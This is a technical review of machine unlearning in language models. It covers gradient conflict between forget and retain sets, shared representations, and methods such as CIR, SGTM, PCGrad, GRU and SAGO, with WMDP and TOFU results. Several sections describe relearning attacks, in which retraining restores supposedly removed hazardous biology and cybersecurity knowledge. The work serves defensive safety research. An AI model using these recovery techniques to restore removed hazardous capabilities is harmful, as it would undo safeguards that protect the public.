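A developer who builds a forget set usually can't see what the model knows. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences using gradient ascent on TOFU. They chose 20 of the invented authors and divided 15 facts about each into three equal groups. The model had learned two of these groups, but the deletion request covered only one of them. It had never learned the facts in the remaining group, which some requests included anyway. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer after 60 steps:

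| Facts | Before unlearning | Request covers only learned facts | Request also covers facts never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not requested, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Forgetting some facts about an author had almost no targeted effect on the other facts about the same author. The probability of those other facts fell to 0.624, close to the 0.658 for facts about authors whom the request didn't mention. Kim and colleagues found the same in the gradients, where the update for the requested facts had almost no effect on the omitted ones after they subtracted the general damage.

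This should concern anyone removing a hazardous topic, because the forget set is only a sample of that topic. However, the facts about a TOFU author are largely arbitrary, and real facts about a subject may overlap more.

Expanding the unlearning request to include facts the model never knew hardly changed forgetting but did a lot of damage to other knowledge. The gap between the requested facts and facts about other authors was 0.35 for the narrower request but only 0.12 for the broader one, so most of the apparent forgetting under the broader request was general decline.

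If dilution were the only effect, forgetting would be slower under the broader request, since half of that request has nothing to remove. It was slower at first: after 12 steps, the probability of the requested facts was 0.921 under the narrower request and 0.983 under the broader one. By step 24, the broader request had caught up.

The lengths of the gradients probably explain the change. The averaging formula assumes equal lengths, but under gradient ascent an answer's gradient tends to be longer when its probability is lower. A model gives a low probability to answers it never learned, so their gradients can dominate the average. Kim and colleagues also found that the gradient on these unknown facts had a much larger dot product with the ordinary prediction gradient on facts about other authors than the gradient on the requested facts did. Gradient ascent on the unknown facts therefore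 also raises the loss on knowledge the model should keep.

Forget sets for hazardous topics probably contain many facts that the model hasn't memorised, because a model with 7 billion parameters can't memorise every detail in a collection of research papers. The imbalance between memorised and unmemorised facts should affect RMU less, since its forget loss doesn't depend on answer probabilities.

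Kim and colleagues address this by building the forget set from the model's own answers. Their method, CONFS, repeatedly asks the model about the target, splits its replies into single facts, and keeps the ones that appear consistently. This avoids trying to unlearn facts that aren't in the model, but it can miss knowledge that ordinary questions don't bring out.

### When agreement keeps a model in place

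Chang and Khanna (2026) argue in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* that strong agreement within a forget set can make gradient ascent stall, which seems to contradict the account above.

Chang and Khanna start from a model at a minimum of its training loss and assume that every example's gradient is zero there. If the weights move from the minimum by a small displacement w, example i has a gradient of Hᵢ·w, where the matrix Hᵢ describes the curvature of that example's loss. They count unlearning as successful if the updates move the weights ever further from the minimum, and as a failure if the weights return to it.

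They measure agreement with a quantity called coherence, σ, which depends on how closely the examples' curvatures line up. In a simple case, each of n examples has a loss that curves in only one direction, equally strongly, and any two of those directions have a cosine of ρ. The definition for a single set of examples then gives

σ = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

The coherence σ is n times the squared length in the averaging formula, so the agreement that makes a mean gradient longer also raises coherence. For 16 examples, σ is 8.5 when ρ is 0.5 and 2.5 when ρ is 0.1. Chang and Khanna prove that the weights must leave the minimum if the curvature exceeds a threshold proportional to a version of σ that covers the forget and retain sets together.

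The result depends on randomness in the choice of batches. When each update combines descent on the retain set with weaker ascent on the forget set, the average update pulls the weights back towards the minimum, and only differences between batches can drive them away. If all the examples have the same curvature, the batches are nearly identical and the weights stay near the minimum. In simulations with artificial losses, the boundary between weights returning to the minimum and escaping it closely matched the theory, but the forget set had a weight of only 0.1, so the retain term dominated.

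Chang and Khanna extend the argument to gradient ascent without a retain term, but this step doesn't follow from their model. With H for the average curvature of the forget set, the average update multiplies the weights' displacement by

I + η·H

The displacement therefore grows in every direction in which the forget loss curves upwards, and it grows faster when the examples agree. If the losses on 16 examples each curve with strength k, a full-batch step at learning rate η multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηk when they all curve in the same direction, but by only 1 + ηk/16 when their directions are perpendicular. The paper's lower bound on the distance from the minimum also grows without limit in this case. According to the paper, a small learning rate can make the divergence slow, but a simpler explanation for a slow start is that a model has very small gradients on text it has memorised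 well.

In an experiment with a real image classifier, researchers trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 images with different amounts of added noise. They expected more noise to force the model to memorise individual images and so lower the coherence. They then unlearned 10% of the images, with a weight of 0.3 on forgetting and 0.7 on retaining. After 450 steps, the average forget loss was 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with a medium amount and 5.6 with the most. This fits their prediction that memorised examples are easier to forget, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. Noise also makes the forget images less similar to the retained ones, which would weaken the opposition from the retain set. A rising forget loss could also come from general damage to the model.

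Most of these findings are compatible if we account for the retain term. When only the forget loss is active, agreement makes each step more effective, as the averaging formula predicts. When a strong retain term holds the model near its starting point and random differences between batches are needed to move it away, agreement can slow forgetting. The vision-language results also fit, because Lee, Jang and colleagues got little forgetting until they made the targets agree.

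Random targets seem to be an exception. Chang and Khanna recommend giving forget examples random labels to break the agreement among them, whereas the random targets in *Beyond Forgetting* prevented forgetting. The two kinds of target differ in their average. A classifier trained on labels drawn at random from all the classes learns to give every class the same probability, which is a reasonable form of ignorance. The random shifts in RAd average to zero, which leaves the original activations in place.

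These results don't show whether agreement between gradients leads to removal or only to faster suppression. In the calculation with 1,000 facts, agreement lowered the forget loss almost entirely through the shared direction, leaving each fact's own direction nearly untouched. But gradient difference seems to have removed most of Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays, whose gradients probably share a direction because the facts all have the same format. A direct test would vary how much the gradients in a forget set agree, unlearn to the same accuracy each time, and compare recovery rates after retraining.

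## Shared representations as a source of conflict

When a model processes two facts with the same internal features, which researchers call entanglement, the gradients for those facts overlap. Entanglement could help explain why unlearning does damage and why unlearning is easy to undo. Changing a shared feature to forget one fact harms the other facts that rely on it, and later training on those other facts tends to repair the feature.

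### Activation times gradient

In a single weight matrix, the overlap has a simple form. Suppose the matrix W turns an activation a into the output W·a, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. For one token, the gradient with respect to the matrix is

g·aᵀ

This is a table with the entry gᵢ·aₖ in row i and column k. The gradient for a longer text is the sum of one such table per token. The dot product of the tables for two tokens factorises:

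(g₁·a₁ᵀ)·(g₂·a₂ᵀ) = (g₁·g₂) × (a₁·a₂)

In a given weight matrix, the cosine between two tokens' updates equals the cosine between their output gradients times the cosine between their activations. The updates therefore interfere only if both the output gradients and the activations overlap.

This example uses invented numbers. Two facts each have one token, whose activation and output gradient both have length 1. The two activations share a direction that accounts for 90% of their squared length, and the two output gradients share a direction that accounts for half of theirs. The rest is specific to each fact. The activations therefore have a cosine of 0.9 and the output gradients a cosine of 0.5, so the two updates have a cosine of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A gradient-ascent step that raises the loss on the target fact by η also raises the loss on the other fact by 0.45η. If the other fact is in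 the retain set, with the ordinary prediction loss, the forget and retain gradients are 117 degrees apart.

Removing the common parts before multiplying prevents this damage, but it also weakens the forgetting:

| Common part removed from | Rise in loss on target fact | Rise in loss on other fact | Length of update | Rise on target per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00η | 0.45η | 1.00η | 1.00 |
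| Gradient | 0.50η | 0 | 0.71η | 0.71 |
| Activation | 0.10η | 0 | 0.32η | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.05η | 0 | 0.22η | 0.22 |

Removing both parts reduces conflict with other facts, but the weights then have to move about 4.5 times as far for the same amount of forgetting. Filtering one of the two vectors would be enough if the developer knew the common part exactly. With only an estimate, filtering both is safer, because the remaining conflict depends on the product of the two leftover overlaps.

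### Unlearning one capital city

Sondej and Yang computed the update that makes Llama-3.2-1B unlearn "Paris" as the ending of "The capital of France is" and compared it with the update for "Madrid" in the matching sentence about Spain. The cosine similarity between the two updates was 0.84, and they conclude that unlearning the French capital disrupts the Spanish one 84% as strongly. They didn't measure the loss on the Spanish sentence, so the 84% figure is exact only for small steps and gradients of equal length.

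An overlap of 0.84 is still large. If the Spanish sentence were the whole retain set, with equal gradient lengths and λ at 1, the forget and retain gradients would be 147 degrees apart. A step using their sum would then lower the forget loss by only 0.16η instead of η.

Unlearning the fact that Paris is the capital of France can interfere with other knowledge because a model can make "Paris" less likely in many ways. It can lose the link between France and Paris, but also the meaning of "capital" or the tendency to give an answer after "is". Sondej and Yang found that the activations just before the answer were very similar across facts, and that the gradients were similar too, but less so.

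The original update overlapped with the update for the same fact by 54% in German, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. More distant facts overlapped by around 8%, and false statements hardly at all. The update for "Paris" has more in common with a different fact in nearly the same words than with the same fact in German. This pattern of overlap damages other facts and also leaves gaps, since a forget set in English would barely affect the Portuguese version. These figures come from one unlearned fact in one small model, so the ordering is more informative than the percentages.

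### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

CIR, Sondej and Yang's filter, takes the common components out of the activations and gradients before it forms the update. It assumes that whatever many texts have in common is irrelevant to the target. For each MLP module it trains, the method works as follows:

1. Run the forget text through the model once without changing the weights. Record the activations that enter the module and the gradients at its output.
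2. Compute the mean of the activations and their principal components, the directions in which they vary most around the mean. Do the same for the gradients.
3. Go through the forget text again. From each activation, subtract the part along the mean and then the parts along the leading components. Filter each gradient in the same way.
4. Multiply the filtered gradients by the filtered activations, add up the results over the tokens, and use the sum as the update.
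5. If desired, take a training step on retain text.
6. Recompute the means and components after each pass through the forget text, because they drift as the weights change.

Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and anything between 12 and 48 worked about as well. They also tried deleting whole entries of the activations and gradients, which removes entire columns and rows of the update. In their capitals example, this cut the ratio of damage to useful forgetting to 5%, compared with 33% for a filter that selects individual weights. Projecting out directions worked better still, because a single entry usually helps encode several features.

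The components worked best when they came from the forget text itself. CIR therefore removes what the forget sentences have in common, including the kind of shared direction that produced 99% of the forgetting in the calculation with 1,000 facts. Forgetting then has to come from directions specific to each fact.

Sondej and Yang paired the filter with a new forget loss. With m for a module's current output and m₀ for its original output, the loss is

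L_forget = average over forget text of max(0, m·m₀) / (average squared length of m₀)

The dot product of the two outputs reaches zero once they are perpendicular. It was chosen over cosine similarity because a model can lower the cosine just by adding a large unrelated vector to the output, which disrupts everything else.

A test on cybersecurity questions measured the effects of the CIR filter and the loss separately. All the runs had the same limit on damage, used no retain text and trained layers 6 to 12. After retraining, a model unlearned with the loss from Circuit Breakers scored 57.2%. Adding CIR lowered the score to 43.7%, and then switching to the new loss lowered it to 37.4%, so CIR gave about two thirds of the improvement.

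#### The main comparison

For the main comparison, Sondej and Yang unlearned hazardous facts from Llama-3.1-8B and then retrained it on other facts from the same field, as Deeb and Roger had done. On cybersecurity, CIR reduced post-retraining accuracy 30 times as much as the better of gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, even though its damage limit was 0.1% and theirs was 3%. Like the 80-fold ratio on biology, this ratio has a denominator close to zero. The test was also small. Only about 33 of the 165 cybersecurity questions were left for the final evaluation, so each counted for three percentage points.

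The other methods showed signs of conflict during training. Small changes in their settings could shift the balance between forgetting and retaining. In the cybersecurity run with Circuit Breakers, much of the forgetting abruptly reversed partway through. Sondej and Yang think the method had damaged general features that the model also uses to process the retain text, so training on that text repaired them.

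The retain term was still necessary with CIR. Without the retain term, and with the same 0.1% limit, accuracy after retraining was 41% on cybersecurity and 51% on biology, so the filter alone left a lot of knowledge recoverable, especially in biology.

### Forgetting that comes with damage

Sondej and Yang also claim that the damage done during unlearning predicts how much forgetting an attacker can undo. They did 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining, and recorded the WMDP accuracy when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%. Retraining usually reversed the forgetting achieved after that point, but it raised accuracy at most to about the recorded level, so the earlier forgetting lasted.

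Shared features are a plausible explanation for how Deeb and Roger recovered "forgotten" facts by training on unrelated ones. If unlearning breaks a feature that both hazardous and harmless text activate, retraining on any text that activates the feature can repair it and bring back the forgotten facts.

The threshold is less certain. Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held in their runs, so those runs can't also confirm it. Forgetting after the 0.1% point also comes later in the run, when accuracy is lower and there is more to regain.

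Results from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* break the 0.1% rule in both directions. In one CIR run, the WikiText loss had risen by only 0.01%, but retraining still raised cybersecurity accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9%. In another, on the dates of historical events, the WikiText loss rose by 10%, and retraining raised accuracy only from 30.7% to 37.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because the rule concerns the loss on retain text and the study measured damage on WikiText. Even so, these results are a reason not to treat a rise of less than 0.1% as a guarantee against relearning.

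### Testing the filter with other losses

The same May 2026 study tested CIR with RMU as well as with Sondej and Yang's own loss, labelled "MLP" in the table. It used Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy as the average probability of the correct option. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology, 68.4% on the dates and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Target | Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU | Rise in WikiText loss |
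|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 | 20.7% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 | 0.6% |
| Cybersecurity | MLP | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 | 13.2% |
| Cybersecurity | MLP + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 | 0.1% |
| Biology | RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 30.0% |
| Biology | RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 | 1.0% |
| Biology | MLP | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 | 36.4% |
| Biology | MLP + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 | 0.1% |
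| Dates | RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 | 20.4% |
| Dates | RMU + CIR | 30.7 | 37.4 | 57.1 | 10.2% |
| Dates | MLP | 27.0 | 51.5 | 60.8 | 23.9% |
| Dates | MLP + CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 64.6 | 1.0% |

On biology, adding CIR to RMU reduced the loss of MMLU accuracy from 19.6 points to 1.4, eliminating almost all the damage to general knowledge. But accuracy after retraining was only 2.2 points lower with CIR, at 47.6% instead of 49.8%. The cybersecurity results followed the same pattern. On the dates, adding CIR left MMLU almost unchanged but prevented most of the recovery. Evidently, a method can reduce collateral damage without making forgetting last, and vice versa, although CIR's own loss function often does both.

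CIR helps RMU little on WMDP, possibly because RMU gives every token the same target. RMU's gradient at the chosen layer, 2(h − c·u), includes the term −2c·u for every token. CIR removes what the gradients have in common, so it may remove much of this term, which moves activations towards the target. The study didn't test this explanation, and RMU with CIR still brought accuracy close to chance.

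#### Why common directions recover

The study's explanation for recovery extends the activation-times-gradient formula to retraining. The attacker's updates are also products of gradients and activations, so they act most strongly where both vary most. Consider a weight change that reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction. In a simplified model of retraining, the share of this change that survives T steps is about

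exp(−η·α·β·T)

where α measures the strength of the attacker's activations along the input direction and β the strength of the gradients along the output direction. Suppose an attack reverses 90% of a change that lies in common directions on both sides. If α and β are each a tenth as large, the same attack reverses only about 2%. CIR should therefore push forgetting into places that retraining barely reaches. The model assumes that retraining heads back towards the original weights, and that the directions common in the forget text are also common in the attacker's text.

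The study's own method, MCU, extends the projection from RMU-MCU to other activation-based forget losses. Without CIR, MCU lowered WMDP accuracy after retraining by only 0.7 to 3.8 points. It had a larger effect when added to CIR. In the cleanest comparison, between MLP runs with nearly the same accuracy before retraining, adding MCU lowered accuracy after retraining from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology, though the cybersecurity run took about twice as many steps.

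A control supports the focus on the strongest directions. Removing them gave 31.6% on cybersecurity, while removing the same number of middle-ranked or random directions gave 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively. On biology the gap was only about three points, or about one question out of the roughly 29 in the final test.

The study's full results are less favourable to MCU than its main table, which omits the runs with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM trains a model towards weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. The study concludes that SAM brings limited and inconsistent gains. But on cybersecurity, SAM with CIR and the MLP loss held accuracy after retraining to 28.5%, compared with 31.6% for MCU, and kept MMLU at 65.3%. For SAM with the MLP loss alone, the five numbers for cybersecurity are identical to those for the dates, so at least one set is probably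 a copying error.

### Separating a topic during pre-training

CIR works on a model that has already mixed its features. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to keep a topic separate from the start. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of each layer for the topic and controls which weights each training text can change:

- Text that a classifier labels as belonging to the topic changes only the reserved weights.
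- For a sample of the other text, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so that it learns to do without them.
- All remaining text trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Labelled text never changes the other weights, so its gradients can't encode the topic in features that the rest of the model uses.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used biology, 3.7% of the text, as the topic. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They then retrained the finished model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model:

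| Method | Retraining steps to recover biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU on an ordinary model | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, SGTM comes as close to removal as data filtering does, as expected if the shared weights hold little biology. Some of its resistance may come from general weakness, because the SGTM model was also slightly worse at everything else. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues retrained filtered models whose initial training they had stopped early. In that comparison, the later part of SGTM's recovery matched that of a model with only the biology articles removed from its training data.

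The method also tolerates missed labels, a common problem with filtering. In a smaller experiment on English and Spanish stories, Spanish was the topic to remove, and the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. Shilov and colleagues think that once labelled text has trained the reserved weights to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text uses them too and so mostly updates them. Gradient measurements support this, since Spanish text changed the reserved weights proportionally more than the others even without masking.

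SGTM reduced performance on general knowledge by as much as a cut of about 5% in training compute would. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the reduction was equivalent to a 38% cut, compared with 7% for removing only the biology articles and 67% for also removing the related subjects. The models were too small for WMDP, so all of these results concern prediction loss, not hazardous abilities. Developers also have to choose the topic before training, so they cannot use the method on existing models.

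### Changing the model and nothing else

None of this evidence isolates entanglement, because CIR changes the unlearning method and experiments that vary the similarity of the retain set change the data. *SCOPE* (2026) offers a correlation from another setting, the removal of whole classes from classifiers. It predicted the damage to the retained classes from the geometry of the features alone and accounted for between 93% and 100% of the variation in the measured damage. Erasing the same number of random directions did far less damage, so the harm came from removing directions the classes shared rather than from the number removed.

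Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt came closer to a direct test in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026). They kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied only the model. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text, with SGTM's masking switched on for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They left the reserved weights in place afterwards, so every model retained its biology knowledge.

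To check that masking controlled how entangled the representations were, the researchers averaged the final-layer activations over each passage and measured how far biology passages lay from the others. By all three measures they used, the separation grew with the amount of masking, with the largest increase between 40% and 60%. The six models therefore fall roughly into two groups, three entangled and three separated.

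Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology with three methods:

- Weighted gradient ascent, which concentrates on tokens that the model predicts confidently and includes a retain term.
- RMU.
- Weight divergence, which trains on retain text while pushing the weights away from their starting values, without using the forget text at all.

They tried four to six settings per method, with five runs of each, and compared the rise in retain loss at the point where the biology loss had risen by 0.4. (A rise of that size means that the typical probability of the true token has dropped by about a third.)

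| Method | Retain cost in the ordinary model, relative to the most separated models | Exceptions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | The two groups separate clearly |
| RMU | About 4 times | The model with 20% masking did as well as the separated group |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times | The error ranges overlap |

The weak result for weight divergence makes sense because the method never computes a forget gradient, so whatever biology shares with other text can affect it only indirectly. With RMU, the increases in loss were about a hundredth of those with weight divergence, so a ratio of four is a small absolute difference.

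Medicine, chemistry and environmental science were a harder test because the unlearning methods used no text on these subjects. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the ordinary model as to the separated ones. Under weight divergence, the models ranked in the same order, but the error ranges overlapped. Under RMU, the models had no clear order.

This is the best causal evidence so far that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging, but it has a weakness, which Wybitul and colleagues partly acknowledge when they note that changing the training procedure may have altered other properties of the models. The most obvious candidate is where the models store biology. SGTM is designed to concentrate a topic in a few weights, so the separated models probably also store biology in fewer weights, which might make it easier for an unlearning method to target. The results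 fit either explanation. The experiment also used only one pre-trained model at each level of masking. The five runs repeated only the unlearning, so chance differences between models could account for oddities such as the 20% model's results under RMU.

The experiment does not show whether unlearning removed the biology knowledge, because it measured the damage per unit of forgetting but did not retrain the models to see whether the knowledge returned. It also did not measure the angle between the forget and retain gradients, so the claim that shared activations lead to conflicting gradients depends on the formula.

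### Models that train for much longer

Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, measured gradients. Some models first memorise their training data and only much later begin to do well on new examples, which is called grokking. Earlier research suggests that models become more modular when they grok. Liang and Li therefore compared image classifiers from before and after grokking, using CIFAR-10 photographs and a forget set drawn from two of the ten classes.

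After grokking, the cosine between the prediction-loss gradients for forget and retain images fell from 0.990 to 0.521 in a simple network and from 0.999 to 0.426 in a ResNet. Gradient ascent reverses the forget gradient, so the angle between the forget and retain gradients fell from 172 to 121 degrees in the simple network and from 177 to 115 degrees in the ResNet. The conflict was therefore much weaker after grokking but still substantial. The similarity between the activations for forget and retain images also fell, from 0.459 to 0.129, as expected from the activation-times-gradient formula.

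Liang and Li explain the lower cosines with a model in which each image activates a random fraction p of a network's modules, which makes the expected cosine proportional to p. From the measured cosines, they infer that grokked networks use about half of their modules per image. They didn't count the active modules independently, so this estimate restates the cosine measurement and doesn't test the explanation.

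Unlearning worked better after grokking. When applied to the grokked ResNet to forget 15% of the images in the two classes, SCRUB lowered accuracy on those images from 100% to 79.5%, while accuracy on new images stayed at about 81%. This is close to the right result, because a network that had never seen the forget images should do about as well on them as on new ones. Before grokking, SCRUB lowered accuracy on the forget images only from 86.3% to 85.4%, well above the 73% on new images. But the grokked network had trained for about 500,000 steps and was better at the task before unlearning, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from weaker conflict.

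The evidence from language models is thinner. Phi-1.5, a small model, never grokked TOFU as a whole, so Liang and Li compared individual examples. They counted an example as "locally grokked" if its loss barely fell between the 20th and 100th passes through the data, and as ungrokked if its loss fell by more than 0.5. This criterion may only separate facts the model learned quickly from facts it learned slowly.

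Forgetting was scored by how much of an answer an attacker could extract. For sets of 50 examples, the score before unlearning was 0.597. Gradient ascent lowered it to 0.344 for the quickly learned facts and to 0.518 for the others, with less harm to retained facts. Under RMU the scores were 0.560 and 0.586, so RMU's effectiveness depended little on how the model had learned a fact.

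## Taking the conflicting part out of the update

If conflict between gradients limits forgetting, removing it from each update should let a model forget more for the same loss of capability. Several methods do this by changing how they combine the forget and retain gradients. Many of them keep the losses unchanged, so comparing them with an ordinary weighted sum is close to a direct test of the interference account. Most of the papers instead measure how much capability the model retains at roughly equal forgetting.

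### Projecting each gradient off the other

PCGrad comes from a 2020 paper by Yu and colleagues on models that learn several tasks at once. When two gradients have a negative dot product, PCGrad removes from each one the part that opposes the other. For unlearning, this gives

g_f′ = g_f − (g_f·g_r / |g_r|²)·g_r

g_r′ = g_r − (g_f·g_r / |g_f|²)·g_f

and the update is −η(g_f′ + g_r′). If the dot product isn't negative, PCGrad uses the ordinary sum.

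Since g_f′ is perpendicular to g_r, and g_r′ is perpendicular to g_f, each projected gradient affects only its own loss to first order. If φ is the angle between the original gradients, the forget loss falls by η|g_f|²·sin²φ and the retain loss by η|g_r|²·sin²φ.

If the forget and retain gradients, g_f and g_r, both have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, their dot product is −0.5. PCGrad changes them to g_f′ = g_f + 0.5g_r and g_r′ = g_r + 0.5g_f, which add up to 1.5(g_f + g_r). This only makes the summed update 50% longer. The forget loss falls by 0.75η instead of 0.50η, the same as if the learning rate η had been raised by 50% without PCGrad.

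If the retain gradient is doubled in length, the dot product is −1, and the plain sum lowers the retain loss by 3η but leaves the forget loss unchanged. PCGrad's update is 2g_f + 1.25g_r, which lowers the forget loss by 0.75η and the retain loss by 3η. Changing the learning rate of the plain sum couldn't produce this result, because PCGrad's update has a different direction. Part of the gain comes from a longer step, since PCGrad's step has length 2.29η and the plain sum's has length 1.73η. Scaled to the plain sum's length, PCGrad's step would lower the forget loss by 0.57η and the retain loss by 2.27η.

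At 120 degrees, PCGrad and the plain sum lower the retain loss equally when the retain gradient is twice as long as the forget gradient. If it is three times as long, the plain sum raises the forget loss by 0.5η and lowers the retain loss by 7.5η, while PCGrad lowers the forget loss by 0.75η and the retain loss by 6.75η. PCGrad therefore helps forgetting most when the retain gradient is much longer than the forget gradient.

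### Projecting only the forget gradient

Later unlearning methods mostly change the forget gradient and leave the retain gradient unchanged. In *GRU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for the update closest to the original forget gradient that, to first order, doesn't raise the retain loss. The solution is g_f′ when the gradients conflict and g_f when they don't. Their method, gradient rectified unlearning, applies this update without adding the retain gradient.

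When the forget and retain gradients are 120 degrees apart, GRU lowers the forget loss by 0.75η, regardless of the retain gradient's length. The update is 0.87η long, so the loss falls by 0.87 per unit of length. According to the theorem by Chen, Niu and colleagues, no step can lower the forget loss more per unit of length at this angle without harming retention.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, treat retention as the main task and forgetting as a secondary one. Their version of PCGrad projects the forget gradient and then adds the whole retain gradient. The table compares these rules at 120 degrees, with a forget gradient of length 1 and all falls in units of η:

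| Update | Forget loss, equal lengths | Retain loss, equal lengths | Forget loss, retain gradient doubled | Retain loss, retain gradient doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 3.00 |
| PCGrad, both gradients projected | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Forget gradient projected, retain gradient added | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 4.00 |
| GRU | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Xiao and colleagues' rule produces less forgetting per step than the plain sum does. To make up for this, a developer has to reduce the retain weight or train for longer, so the rule is better only if the model keeps more capability than it would with the plain sum at the same level of forgetting.

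GRU can also start from an objective that already has a retain term, such as gradient difference. If the forget and retain gradients are equally long and 120 degrees apart, their sum doesn't oppose the retain gradient, so GRU leaves it unchanged. GRU changes the sum only when the forget gradient is long enough that following the sum would raise the retain loss. Wang, Wang and colleagues expect this to be common, because the forget term tends to dominate gradient difference.

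In the reported tests on TOFU, GRU improved both forgetting and general ability for all five base methods and both models. For gradient ascent on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, the log of the forgetting score rose from −16.93 to −3.52. The score is the p-value of a test that compares the model with a retrained one, so −3.52 corresponds to about 0.03, just short of the usual pass mark of 0.05. As with NPO's retain term, however, models that remain fluent score higher. Gradient ascent alone had reduced general ability to zero, so GRU could have improved the forgetting score by damaging the model less, without making it forget more.

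### Choosing weight by weight

SAGO, the main method in Xiao and colleagues' paper, compares the signs of the forget and retain gradients at each weight. The update uses the forget gradient's entry where the signs agree and the retain gradient's entry where they differ.

A model with two weights shows how this differs from projection. Let the forget gradient be (3, 2) and the retain gradient (1, −3), so that their dot product is −3. The table lists the vector that each rule multiplies by −η, and the resulting falls in units of η:

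| Rule | Vector | Fall in forget loss | Fall in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (4, −1) | 10 | 7 |
| Forget gradient projected, retain gradient added | (4.3, −1.9) | 9.1 | 10 |
| SAGO | (3, −3) | 3 | 12 |
| GRU | (3.3, 1.1) | 12.1 | 0 |

SAGO protects retention best and forgets least, because at the second weight it moves against the forget gradient. GRU moves the second weight in the direction that harms retention, and its change to the first weight exactly offsets that harm. An adaptive optimiser can stop the two effects from cancelling. If AdamW acts like sign descent, GRU's vector becomes (1, 1) and raises the retain loss by 2η, whereas SAGO's becomes (1, −1) and lowers it by 4η. A sign rule still protects retention after each entry is rescaled by a positive factor, because the signs don't change, but AdamW's running averages can reverse some of them.

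Xiao and colleagues tested both rules on Zephyr-7B with three forget losses, each combined with ordinary training on Wikitext. They unlearned biology and cybersecurity in separate runs:

| Forget loss | Combination | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 |
| Gradient ascent | Plain sum | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 55.6 |
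| Gradient ascent | PCGrad | 24.5 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent | SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 26.2 | 59.7 |
| NPO | Plain sum | 30.5 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| NPO | PCGrad | 32.9 | 55.4 | 30.8 | 57.5 |
| NPO | SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | 29.6 | 58.5 |
| SimNPO | Plain sum | 26.1 | 26.7 | 31.4 | 51.4 |
| SimNPO | PCGrad | 28.7 | 56.4 | 31.1 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 29.1 | 58.3 |

The headline result is for SimNPO on biology, where the model kept 44.6% of its original MMLU score with the plain sum, 94.0% with PCGrad and 96.0% with SAGO. The 44.6% makes the plain sum look better than it was, since a model that guessed every answer would keep 42%. Counting only the score above chance, the three shares are 5%, 90% and 93%, so the plain sum removed almost all of the ability that MMLU measures.

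The size of the gain therefore depends on how well the plain sum's weights were chosen. Xiao and colleagues adjusted the loss weights to match the baseline's forgetting, and these may not be the weights that give the baseline its best MMLU score. RMU is also a weighted sum. In Fang and colleagues' runs on the same model, it reached 29.2% on biology and lost 1.2 points of MMLU, while SimNPO with SAGO reached 28.2% and lost 2.4 points. The set-ups differ, but SAGO seems to bring output-based losses to about the level that RMU reaches without it.

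Xiao and colleagues also measured cosines over 100 steps of the cybersecurity runs with gradient ascent:

| Combination | Forget and retain gradients | Update and forget gradient | Update and retain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| PCGrad | −0.52 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| SAGO | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

For a plain gradient step, the cosine between the update and the forget gradient is the amount of forgetting per unit of step length, as a fraction of the maximum possible. SAGO cut this cosine by two thirds. All three models still ended close to chance on the cybersecurity questions, so the plain sum produced more forgetting than it needed to reach that level. These runs are good evidence that conflict damages retained capability, but they don't show that it limits forgetting.

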